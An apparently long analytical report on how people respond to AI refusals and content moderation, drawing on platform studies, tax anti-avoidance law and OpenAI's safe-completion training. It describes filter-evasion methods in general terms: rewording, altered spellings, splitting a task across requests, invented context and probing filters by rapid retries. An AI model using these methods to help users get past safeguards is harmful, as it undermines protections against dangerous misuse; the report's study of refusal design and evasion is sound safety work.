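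Kireyev's logs provide a little evidence of what users do after a refusal. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the chance that a user continued the conversation by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6. The intervals for the two estimates overlap considerably, and long refusals may differ from short ones in more than length. Users who continued may have accepted an alternative, explained the request or tried to get around the refusal.

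### The missing test of the advice

None of these experiments included a message advising people to reword, and no published study appears to have varied such advice and recorded what users did next. The logs don't show whether a user had read a help page, so researchers can't tell who followed official advice and who would have reworded anyway.

These studies also don't show whether the refused requests were permitted. An explicit story might be within the usage policy or outside it, and the sender's purpose is usually unknown. The 36% success rate for resends therefore includes both permitted requests that were wrongly refused at first and prohibited requests that got through when resent. The invented example needed separate pass rates for permitted and prohibited requests, which these studies don't provide.

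The age of the data is also a problem. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023, and the WildChat conversations in Kireyev's study run from 2023 to July 2025. Both sets predate Fable 5, which has separate filters and a fallback model. Someone whose request goes to a fallback model, instead of being refused with an apology as in 2023, may get a usable answer at once and have no reason to try again, or may edit the message to get back to the stronger model.

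A provider could run the missing experiment by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups of blocked users. Kireyev points out that experiments on refusal itself raise an ethical problem, because the provider would have to answer some risky requests that it would normally refuse. An experiment on advice would not require that, since the filter could treat every group's requests the same way. Some advice might still help more forbidden requests get past the filter, so a provider would have reason to begin with low-risk subjects. It would also need to follow users into new conversations and have reviewers judge a sample of the original requests against the usage policy. Without that review, it could learn that a message made people more persistent but not whether their original requests were allowed.

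## How users of online platforms adapt to moderation

Social media companies have run experiments on how people respond to moderation messages, and researchers have studied millions of removed posts. Some studies describe people disguising words to get past a filter, while others find that people break fewer rules after moderation. Both findings can be right, because the studies looked at different users and messages and counted violations differently.

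### Disguised words

Instagram banned searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 by the community that used these tags. Its members had switched to altered spellings, which became more complex over time. Chancellor and colleagues found that the communities using altered tags had 15–30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and more toxic and self-harm content. This doesn't show that the restrictions caused the extra participation, since the most committed members may also have been the most willing to learn new spellings.

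*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) covers more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community. Tag spellings moved further from the originals over time, led by newcomers. Posts with more heavily altered tags received more likes, and newcomers who adopted such spellings tended to stay active for longer. A new spelling could therefore also show that someone belonged to the group, which would give people a reason to keep using it even if the ban ended. In a Georgia Tech press release, Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to help organisations on the page each tag opens, which would remove one reason to alter them.

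Many people who alter a tag to get around moderation may have nothing harmful to post. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), a study of eating-disorder content on TikTok, lists ten such tags, each used between 31 and 138 times. Seven of the ten appeared alongside a recovery tag at least half the time. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of videos with such tags, and most of the summaries were about recovery. Some users may have added a recovery tag as cover, and a description can misrepresent a video. Even so, a filter that treated every altered tag as harmful would probably catch many people who were trying to get better.

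Interviews with 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022 help explain why people disguise material that platforms permit. Many had learned by trial and error which subjects triggered moderation, and others had read the guidelines or copied other creators. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, found that TikTok removed a video with the word "harassment" written out but left it up when the word was partly obscured. Most thought the automated system ignored context, and some used coded words as a precaution in videos that broke no rule. The researchers recruited people who already used coded words, so the interviews cannot show how common the practice is.

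In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024), a researcher reports that TikTok users of all backgrounds censor their own language, but that those who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. TikTok publishes no statistics that would show whether its moderation treats these groups differently. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, a study of captions from more than 200,000 film-summary videos on 96 YouTube channels, also describes creators as responding to moderation "as they perceive it". Creators will therefore avoid a word they believe is banned, whether or not it is.

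Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has a chat filter that replaces blocked text with hash marks, so players see at once which part of a message it blocked. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded 336 hours of public chat from four popular games in 2024 and 2025. Software converted the video into 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, or about 4%.

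The researchers then read 12,612 messages to see how 94 users whose messages had been masked behaved. They identified six types of evasion: splitting a message across several lines, rewording it, altering spellings, using code words, replacing letters with symbols or numbers, and trying one variant after another. Splitting was the most frequent type in the sample, but the study gives no rates. Some users only wanted to swear, while others wanted another player's phone number or location. They often tried again within a few lines and refined their attempts.

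Kaushik and Hasan focused on users with at least seven masked messages, where they expected to find evasion, and stopped reading when further cases added no new types. The study is good evidence that masking can start a cycle of trial and error. It does not show how many players give up after one masked message, so it cannot be used to estimate how often players learn to evade the filter.

### Messages after a violation

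Some Roblox players seem to change their behaviour when the platform gives them more feedback. Roblox concedes in *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) that a row of hash marks can leave users with "no guidance on how to rethink their language". In May 2025 it introduced notices telling players that they had broken a rule. In experiments that year, notices combined with temporary chat bans reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%.

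Filtered messages may have dropped partly because players learned to avoid the filter. The drop in penalties is better evidence of improvement, because penalties begin with reports from other players, who can often recognise a disguised insult. But the notices may not explain all of the improvement, since players may have wanted to avoid the penalty rather than learned the rule. According to Roblox's *Why am I getting warnings in chat?*, chat bans grow longer with each violation, and Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes two other experiments in which longer suspensions reduced reoffending.

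On the discussion site Reddit, volunteer moderators sometimes tell people why they removed a post. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), quoted in the forum post *Transparency in moderation really matters*, studied a sample of 32 million posts and found that people who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey in which people who had read the guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. However, moderators decided who received an explanation, and they may have given explanations more often to people who had made an honest mistake.

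Fewer removals can also hide evasion. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, involving 9.3 million users. For each user they estimated the probability of self-censorship, meaning an unusually steep drop in posting, and of resistance, meaning an unusually high rate of further removals. They defined compliance as the absence of both:

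*P*(compliance) = (1 − *P*(self-censorship)) × (1 − *P*(resistance)).

A user with a 10% probability of self-censorship and a 5% probability of resistance would score 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. Someone with the same posting record who had learned to write forbidden posts that moderators missed would get the same score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier findings about explanations may reflect either real compliance or strategic circumvention, and their own measure cannot distinguish between the two.

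Their results suggest that explanations work better for some rules than for others. Average compliance was 0.878 after formatting violations, which are easy to correct, and 0.765 after harmful or illegal content. Reasoned explanations were associated with less resistance after formatting violations, while longer messages were associated with much more resistance after harmful content. Users also complied more after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators. The researchers suggest that an automated message feels less like a personal judgement, which would be encouraging for AI providers, but the messages were not randomly assigned.

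Facebook's automated moderation allows a fairer comparison. A classifier scores comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, and deletes those above a higher one and warns their authors. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults made between June and August 2022. Comments just below and just above the deletion threshold are almost alike, so a sudden difference in their authors' later behaviour is probably due to deletion.

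The threshold was not absolute, since user reports and other systems could lead Facebook to delete a comment below it or spare one above it. The researchers allowed for this with the formula

effect of deletion = (jump in later violations at the threshold) ÷ (jump in the probability of deletion at the threshold).

In an invented example, authors just above the threshold later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than those just below it, and deletion is 50 percentage points more likely above the threshold. The estimated effect is 0.06 ÷ 0.50, or 0.12 fewer violations per deletion.

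The actual effect was about that size. Among people with no recent violations, deleting a comment led to 0.117 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the next week, roughly half the average of 0.23 for those just below the threshold. It also led people to write about 4.6 fewer comments that week, compared with an average of 13. After 28 days, the effect on violations was still clear, but the effect on commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on violations or commenting.

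Only deletion came with a warning, which may explain why hiding had so little effect, but the study cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of losing the comment. It also counts only the violations that Facebook acted on. If some commenters learned to word their threats so that the classifier missed them, the study would record that as an improvement.

### Messages before posting

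Reddit has also tested a tool that tells people about a rule while they are still writing. Moderators set simple conditions, such as requiring every title to end with a question mark, and the tool shows a message or prevents posting when a draft doesn't meet one. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 97,616 people who began a post in one of 33 subreddits in summer 2023. Half saw the guidance. The others could submit anything, but human moderators and AutoModerator, a tool that applies similar conditions, could remove it afterwards.

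| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts not removed | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts not removed | 43.5% | 52.7% |

People who saw the guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. AutoModerator removals fell by 34.9% and reports from other users by 9.4%. Users who saw the guidance also received 36.1% more upvotes, which suggests that their posts suited their communities better. Readers cast those votes, so evading the automated checks cannot easily explain the increase.

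The experiment also produced some evidence of evasion. The number of posts removed by human moderators hardly changed overall, but among people who submitted at least one post, those who received guidance had 17.7% more removals. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people learned from the messages how to alter a forbidden post just enough to pass the automatic checks. In their view, the tool mostly prevents good-faith rule-breaking, by people who don't know the rule, but may make bad-faith rule-breaking easier for people who know the rule and break it anyway.

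The 17.7% figure is weaker evidence than the main results. Guidance led some people to give up before submitting, so those who did submit were no longer a random half of the original group. The figure could also reflect good-faith edits. Someone might add a missing question mark, and a moderator might then remove the post because it was off topic. Without guidance, AutoModerator might have removed the same post for its punctuation before a moderator saw it.

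*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes an experiment by Twitter's researchers on 219,052 people who were about to send a reply that the company's classifier had flagged as offensive. Half saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply, which they could then edit, delete or send unchanged. Over six weeks, people who saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than those who did not, while their total number of replies did not change significantly.

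People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared the original and revised wording of 100 revisions:

| Effect of the revision | Number of 100 |
|---|---|
| Less offensive | 37 |
| Equally offensive: no real change | 23 |
| Equally offensive: a swear word disguised | 18 |
| Equally offensive: other changes | 19 |
| More offensive | 3 |

If the sample is typical, people made about 8% of all prompted replies milder and only disguised a swear word in about 4%. Counting cancelled replies as improvements, improvement was about four times as common as disguise. This is one of the few measurements of how often people make surface edits after an official message, but it is rough because it is based on only 100 revisions. Twitter also let everyone send the original, so nobody needed to disguise anything. If it had blocked the replies, the people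 who sent 69% of them unchanged would have had to edit or give up, and the share of replies with disguised swear words could have been much higher.

Twitter used the same classifier to choose whom to prompt and to count offensive replies afterwards, so some of the 6.4% reduction may come from disguised words that the classifier missed. Other evidence suggests that part of the reduction was real. Independent raters read 1,113 of the edited replies, and a majority of them judged 34% of the replies inoffensive. Among responses from people outside the experiment, 2.9% of those to prompted users' replies counted as offensive, compared with 3.1% in the control group.

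The more often people saw the prompt, the more likely they were to send a reply unchanged. But the prompt also seemed to discourage them from writing offensive replies in the first place. About 4% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second offensive reply, and about 13% fewer wrote a fifth.

### Why the results differ

The difference may be partly due to whether a message explains the rule. Roblox's hash marks show what the filter caught but not why, whereas Reddit's moderators and its drafting tool often give a reason. This is mostly inference, because none of these experiments compared an explained block with an unexplained one, and Facebook and Roblox combined their messages with deletions or chat bans. What the explanation says probably matters too. A message that names a forbidden word shows people what to disguise, but one that says the community doesn't allow requests for medical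 advice is much less help in getting around the filter.

The Reddit experiment better tested the timing of the message. It applied many of the same conditions to both groups, before submission in one and afterwards in the other, and early notice led to more successful posts. However, early notice also came with a message, while people often do not notice when Reddit removes a post later, so the experiment tested timing and explanation together. Early notice lets honest users correct mistakes before they lose anything, but also allows dishonest users to test wordings without risk.

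People who share a rule's aim should be more willing to follow it once they understand it. Someone asking a question on Reddit has no reason to resist adding a question mark, whereas the Instagram users wanted to share what the company was trying to suppress. The higher compliance after formatting violations fits this idea, but this is an inference because none of the studies measured whether people agreed with the rule. The TikTok interviews suggest that agreement is not enough. Several creators believed their videos complied with the guidelines but disguised words anyway, because they did not trust the automated system to recognise that.

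Members of a community can teach each other to evade moderation or to follow the rules. On Instagram, posts with altered spellings earned likes, and newcomers altered the spellings further. On Reddit, moderators can publicly explain why they removed a post. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) used 85.5 million posts to study people who saw such explanations in two large subreddits. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite the study as a sign that bystanders learn a community's norms by example. All of this evidence is observational, and no experiment has varied whether people could share what they had learned.

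It also matters whether a rule concerns wording or substance, although none of these studies set out to test this. Adding a question mark or removing a swear word satisfies a rule about wording. In March 2026 Roblox began rewriting profanity so that other players see a polite version of the message, although the original still counts as a violation. Roblox limited the feature to profanity at launch, and a similar rewrite would not help with a request for a child's phone number, because a politer request breaks the same rule. Much of the evidence for rule learning comes from rules that people can satisfy by changing a few words, whereas a filter against help with biological weapons enforces a rule about substance.

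### From public posts to private requests

An audience limits how far people can disguise a post. TikTok creators needed viewers to find and understand their videos, and a Reddit post that slips past AutoModerator can still be removed by a moderator or reported by a reader. A chatbot request normally has no such audience. The user only needs the chatbot to answer, and no bystander is there to report the exchange. The social reasons to behave better are also weaker, since Twitter's prompt was meant for people who might regret insulting someone in anger, and a person asking a chatbot about chemistry hasn't insulted anyone.

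Roblox chat is the closest match to AI chat in speed, because players learn within seconds whether a message has passed and can send another at once. Reddit's drafting tool also gives immediate feedback, yet it improved posts overall, so quick retries do not always lead to evasion. But Reddit also had moderators who could catch some of the posts that got through. An AI provider that gave equally quick feedback without any later review would give users the same opportunity to probe its filters and would be less likely to notice them doing so.

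Chatbot users also see less of what other users write. The Instagram community developed its spellings in public posts, where likes showed which were popular. Someone who finds a wording that passes an AI filter has to share it elsewhere, as the DALL-E users did, which may slow its spread.

Improvement is also harder to measure when no other people are involved. Upvotes, abuse reports and independent raters provided evidence that did not depend on the filter being studied. If an AI provider changed its error message and then blocked fewer requests, it could not tell from that alone whether users had learned the policy or how to avoid the filter.

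The largest difference may be in who receives the message. Before its experiment, Twitter asked raters to judge 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt, and they considered 95% toxic, so most people who saw the prompt had something to reconsider. An AI filter, however, may mostly block permitted requests, and the students and teachers who sent them have no violation to correct. The TikTok creator who obscured a word in an educational video is a better guide to their behaviour than a Twitter user who reconsidered an insult. An explanation of the policy could still help them by confirming that their request was allowed, but if the filter kept blocking it, they would need another way to get an answer.

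## Judging substance rather than wording

Anyone enforcing a rule about substance has to decide how far to look past the wording. In 1935, the highest courts of the United States and Britain gave nearly opposite answers, four months apart.

### The six-day company and the Duke's gardener

In the American case, *Gregory v. Helvering*, Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had given her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But shareholders owed no tax when they received shares in a "reorganization". The Revenue Act of 1928 defined this as a transfer of assets from one corporation to another, if the first corporation or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards.

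On 18 September 1928 she set up a new company, the Averill Corporation. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which had done no other business, and received the Monitor shares, its only assets. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33, subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, which was taxed much less than a dividend.

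Gregory argued that she had met every part of the definition. The US Supreme Court agreed that taxpayers may use lawful means to reduce their taxes, and it put her motive aside. It asked instead whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". The court took "reorganization" to mean a transfer made to reorganise a business, and it ruled against her because she had not reorganised one.

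The British case concerned Frank Allman, who had been the Duke of Westminster's gardener for more than 27 years. The Duke paid surtax, an extra tax on high incomes. He could not deduct his servants' wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments that a deed obliged him to make. In August 1930 he signed a deed promising Allman £1 18s a week for up to seven years, whether or not Allman kept working for him. The Duke's solicitors told Allman that he could still claim full wages as well, but that they expected him to take only enough to bring his total up to his old wage. About a hundred employees had similar arrangements.

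Allman did the same work for the same money, but the Duke paid less tax. In *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935, reported 1936), the House of Lords ruled four to one for the Duke. Lord Tomlin rejected the idea that a court could ignore the parties' legal rights and tax "the substance of the matter". Lord Atkin dissented, reading the deed and the solicitors' letter together as an agreement that Allman would accept the weekly payment as part of his wages.

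The facts of the two cases explain some of the difference. The Duke took on a real obligation, since Allman could have left his job and kept collecting the money. Lord Macmillan, one of the majority, doubted that many other employers would take that risk. Gregory gave up nothing by creating Averill. Her scheme was like a surface edit, because it changed the form of the transaction and still got her the shares. The Duke's deed was slightly more like narrowing, because it made a real change to his position.

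### Looking at the whole scheme

The House of Lords (1981) limited the Westminster approach in *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*. Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of £187,977 and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It acquired a company, Caithmead, and made it two loans of £218,750, each at 11% interest. Ramsay had a one-time right to raise the interest rate on one loan and lower the rate on the other by the same amount.

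A week later Ramsay raised the interest rate on one loan to 22% and cut the other to zero. It sold the more valuable loan at a gain of £172,731, which it hoped was exempt from tax. As a result, its shares in Caithmead had lost most of their value, and it sold them at a loss of £175,647, which it wanted to set against its original gain. A finance house had lent the money for the loans on terms that ensured it would be repaid. Apart from fees and expenses, Ramsay was in the same financial position as before.

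Each document was genuine. Under a strict reading of the Westminster case, the court would have had to accept the loss and ignore the gain that caused it. Lord Wilberforce held that the principle did not oblige a court to look at a transaction "in blinkers". If people planned a series of steps as a whole, and there was no practical likelihood that they would stop halfway, the court could judge the whole series. Judged as a whole, the scheme had produced neither a gain nor a loss.

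The UK Supreme Court was divided in 2025 over when and how *Ramsay* applies, according to Mondaq's *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf*.

### General anti-avoidance rules

A general anti-avoidance rule is a statute that lets officials disregard an arrangement whose form complies with tax law but whose substance defeats the law's purpose. Britain introduced one, called the "general anti-abuse rule", in the *Finance Act 2013*. Officials first ask whether it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. Many ordinary decisions would meet that condition, so the second condition matters more. An arrangement is abusive only if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

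*General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the British tax authority HMRC, calls this the "double reasonableness" test. To show that a scheme is abusive, an official must consider it unreasonable and also show that nobody could reasonably take the opposite view. Relevant circumstances include whether the result fits the policy behind the law, whether the steps are contrived, and whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in the law. The rule does not apply to a hairdresser who sets up a company partly for the tax treatment, because the law offers that choice.

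If the arrangement is abusive, HMRC makes a "just and reasonable" adjustment. This usually means taxing the person on what they would most likely have done instead, which may not be the alternative with the highest tax.

The guidance also covers what advisers call a bear trap, where a straightforward transaction would trigger an inappropriate tax charge, much like a false positive in a safety filter. A taxpayer may have to take contrived-looking steps to avoid paying tax on more than the real economic gain, and HMRC says it would not generally regard this as abusive. By the same reasoning, a biology teacher who rewords a permitted question is not abusing the filter, however odd the new wording looks.

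The United States put its courts' economic substance doctrine into statute in 2010. A transaction passes the test only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than reducing that tax. Some courts had previously accepted either one alone. Congress let judges decide which transactions the test is relevant to. Unlike Britain's rule, the American test makes no allowance for reasonable disagreement, so the two could treat the same borderline scheme differently.

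### Not knowing what is lawful

People need to know what the law requires to plan their lives, and rules like these make that hard to know in advance. Prebble and Prebble take this objection seriously in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach* (2011). Every law has some borderline cases, but a general anti-avoidance rule may cover only borderline cases, because legislators adopt it for schemes they cannot foresee. Prebble and Prebble compare it with a 1935 decree in Danzig that punished acts contrary to "sound popular feeling".

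Prebble and Prebble conclude that anti-avoidance rules breach the principle of legal certainty but that the breach is justified. They argue that tax avoiders exploit the law's reliance on form, and that a more precise rule would give them something new to work around. They also think certainty matters less in tax law than in criminal law, where someone could go to prison.

The chapter includes some evidence on whether the rules deter honest people. In every reported case that the writers knew of, an informed observer would have recognised the scheme as avoidance. One of the writers had repeatedly asked meetings of tax professionals for examples of legitimate transactions that clients had abandoned out of fear of the rule, and nobody had offered any. This evidence is reassuring but weak, because abandoned plans never reach a court and an informal question at a meeting is a poor way to find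 them.

Judges can also stop applying a rule because they dislike the uncertainty. While Sir Garfield Barwick was Australia's chief justice, his court rarely applied the country's rule against tax avoidance. In one case, a university student's farming interest was a share in a trust that entitled him to one dollar a year. The court let him average his income over several years as a "primary producer", a concession meant for people such as farmers.

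Governments have tried several ways to reduce the uncertainty. In Britain, HMRC must prove abuse, and it must ask an advisory panel whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action before making a final decision to apply the rule. HMRC's commissioners appoint the panel's members, but the members are independent of HMRC. The panel's published opinions help other taxpayers. In August 2026, for example, HMRC published an opinion in which the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) found that a scheme for disguising pay through dual payments was not a reasonable course of action. Duff, in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, recommends writing broad principles alongside detailed tax rules, so that people applying a general rule know what purpose to look for.

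Another remedy is an advance ruling, in which officials tell a taxpayer how they will treat a proposed transaction. New Zealand's tax authority issues rulings that bind it even if they later prove mistaken. Prebble and Prebble are wary of them, partly because some appear to have been questionable. Most rulings on avoidance are also private, and the advisers who hear about them gain an advantage over other advisers. Britain's anti-abuse rule has no advance clearance, although a clearance under another tax provision can give some protection if the taxpayer disclosed everything relevant.

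An AI provider could borrow the double reasonableness test to review reworded requests, and treat the user as evading the filter only if no reasonable reviewer could see the revision as legitimate. That would protect people who had explained themselves badly. The test would suit decisions about suspending accounts better than decisions about releasing dangerous information, where giving everyone the benefit of the doubt could be disastrous.

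### Training a model on the safety of its answer

A provider can also judge substance by looking at the response the user would receive. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse.

The paper's main example is two requests for the same electrical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Either request could have come from someone preparing a firework display or building a bomb. o3 fully answered the one worded as a technical calculation, but gave a one-sentence refusal to the one that asked more openly how to light the charge. A user who received the refusal and followed the usual advice to reword could therefore have obtained the figures o3 had withheld.

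GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the technical version. It explained what it was leaving out, recommended professional safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI calls this kind of reply a safe completion. Yuan and colleagues give an example only for the technical wording, so it does not show whether GPT-5 would treat both versions alike.

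The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, it writes replies and receives a reward for each:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is a helpfulness score and *s* is a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of OpenAI's content policy makes *s* zero, while a minor one only reduces it. A reply can get a high *h* by doing what the user asked or offering useful alternatives. The scores below are invented.

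| Reply to a dual-use request | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete operational instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Under the older training, a bare refusal could be the correct response. This training gives a bare refusal little reward, so the model learns to give the most useful answer it safely can. This is rather like HMRC's "just and reasonable" adjustment, which replaces the abusive result with an ordinary one.

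OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test used to be whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For instance, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with a practical guide.

For a blocked user, a safe completion is also better guidance than "try rephrasing". GPT-5's reply about fireworks identified the details it would not provide and suggested narrower requests it could help with. A professional display operator would still have received less from GPT-5 than from o3, and rewording the question was not supposed to change that.

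### Results against o3

Yuan and colleagues compared the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four replies to each. Automated graders found that GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, gave safe replies more often than o3. The difference was 9 percentage points for dual-use prompts and 10 for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking's safe replies were also more helpful.

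In a separate test, three to five people compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement.

| | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which people found the reply more helpful | 32% | 56% |
| Unsafe replies on biology with moderate or high potential harm | 42.7% | 14.7% |

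The last row comes from an automated test of 620 prompts related to biological risk. It covers only the replies the graders had already marked unsafe, so it measures how bad the failures were, not how often they happened.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on malicious ones overall, with a small decline for malicious requests about illicit behaviour. On biology, it improved helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale but left safety unchanged. Much of GPT-5's advantage over o3 in biological safety may therefore come from its other improvements.

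These tests gave different models the same prompts. They did not give one model several wordings of the same request, which would directly measure how much rewording can still achieve.

The published figures are for GPT-5, and OpenAI has not relied on this training alone for its later models. GPT-5.6 also had the extra checks on biology and cybersecurity requests. Verified access for security work shows that OpenAI still considers some answers suitable only for certain users.

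### Output filters

An output filter applies the same idea without retraining the main model. If two wordings lead to the same answer, a filter that reads only the answer will give it the same score, so asking in a more innocent way won't help the user get past it. This also helps honest users, because an alarming word in the question doesn't matter if the answer is harmless.

That benefit depends on what the filter looks for. An output filter that blocks an entire subject will stop a harmless answer about natural selection just as an input filter would, because its test is too broad even though it checks the right text.

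An output filter can usually only block an answer or let it through, whereas a model trained on safe completions can leave out the dangerous part. Providers can use both, and OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes filtering as one of several layers of protection around GPT-5.

In practice, few systems ignore the request altogether. Anthropic's newer filter checks the question and answer together. The models that score GPT-5's replies during training are also given the user's prompt, and OpenAI's policy is still to refuse when someone states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Someone who removes that statement may get an answer, but if the rest of the system works, it will be a general answer that OpenAI is willing to give anyone.

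### When harm depends on the user

For many dual-use requests, judging the answer would not make rewording harmless, because the harm also depends on who uses the answer. Yuan and colleagues give the example of methods for regaining access to an account, where the same text could help the account's owner or someone trying to break in.

A provider that ignores the user's purpose has to either answer both the owner and the intruder or refuse both. Refusing both prevents the intruder from getting the answer by rewording the request, but it also prevents the owner from getting it by truthfully explaining the context. If the provider considers context, it again has to rely on explanations it cannot verify. Examining the answer more carefully does not solve this problem, because the missing fact is about the person asking.

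Tax officials have an easier task, since they can examine what a taxpayer did. The Supreme Court could decide Gregory's case without considering her motive because Averill's six-day existence was on record. An AI provider has to decide whether to release an answer before the user has done anything with it.

### When a task is spread across requests

A filter can also judge every answer correctly and still miss a harmful task, because someone can divide the task into parts whose answers are each harmless. Yuan and colleagues note a related pattern in which users begin with general discussion under a legitimate pretext and gradually move towards operational detail.

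Prebble and Prebble describe a close parallel in British tax law. A company called Bowater wanted to sell land to a buyer, but a tax on development value applied above £50,000. Bowater divided the ownership into five shares and sold them to five companies in its own group for £36,000 each. Each company then sold its share to the buyer for £50,000, making a profit of only £14,000. In 1988, seven years after *Ramsay*, the House of Lords treated the sales as separate, and Bowater escaped the tax.

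The remedy in *Ramsay* was to judge planned steps together. An AI provider can similarly check a whole conversation or a longer history of the user's requests. But Lord Wilberforce had all the documents, including a letter in which the consultants called their plan a pure tax avoidance scheme. A provider may see only a few of the requests, because the user can send the rest to another company's model. It must also avoid treating every student who asks a series of related questions as someone following a plan.

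### When the judge makes a mistake

The filter or model that checks an answer also makes errors, and users can look for them by rewording their requests. A reworded request may produce an answer that contains the same information in a form that is harder to detect as dangerous. If the filter or model also processes the request, a convincing false explanation may mislead it directly.

Mistakes by the graders can also affect training. If the graders consistently score a certain kind of dangerous answer as safe, training will reward the model for writing it. The human reviewers were a useful check because they worked without OpenAI's policy or automated scores. They judged about 10% of GPT-5's replies in their test to be unsafe. Some of those judgements may reflect disagreement with the policy, but the figure is too high to assume that unsafe answers no longer get through.

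The failures seem to have become less serious, which affects whether advice to reword is worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, the advice restored 63 legitimate answers for each additional miss, a trade-off that a provider could accept more readily if a typical miss revealed only general information. However, each severity rating covers only one reply, and several mild failures could still add up to a serious one if the same person collected them.

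## Telling clarification from learned circumvention

A provider has to compare requests, instead of judging each one alone, to notice that one person is collecting such answers. This can also help it distinguish users who are clarifying a permitted request from users who are applying what they learned from earlier blocks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists the evidence a provider might use: the user's prompt, the model's first reply (which the user may never see), the rest of the conversation, the user's past conversations, other people's conversations, and background information about the user. It also gives reasons to use only some of this evidence, including cost, privacy and the inconvenience of identity checks.

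### What changed between versions

The most direct evidence is the difference between the blocked request and the revised one, but every kind of change has both a suspicious and an innocent explanation.

| Change | Suspicious explanation | Innocent behaviour that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A new goal, but the same answer sought | The user is trying out cover stories | A teacher mentions the exam first and the lesson plan later |
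| Less detail sought | The user intends to ask for the rest later | An administrator only needed to know whether her server was vulnerable |
| Added context | The user made it up | A nurse explains her job |
| New wording only | The user is looking for words the filter misses | A student follows the advice to rephrase |

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured how models respond to some of these changes. They took 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a question from someone on a marketing course about impersonating a celebrity online. A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 models. The researchers then checked how much of the harmless information the user needed appeared in the replies.

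The first replies contained between 10.5% and 37.6% of the needed information, depending on the model. By the end of conversations in which the user explained the purpose, the figure was between 37.0% and 75.2%. Replies to a plain explanation contained 16.4 percentage points more than the model's average reply. Replies to users who only protested or reworded the request contained 7.1 points less than average.

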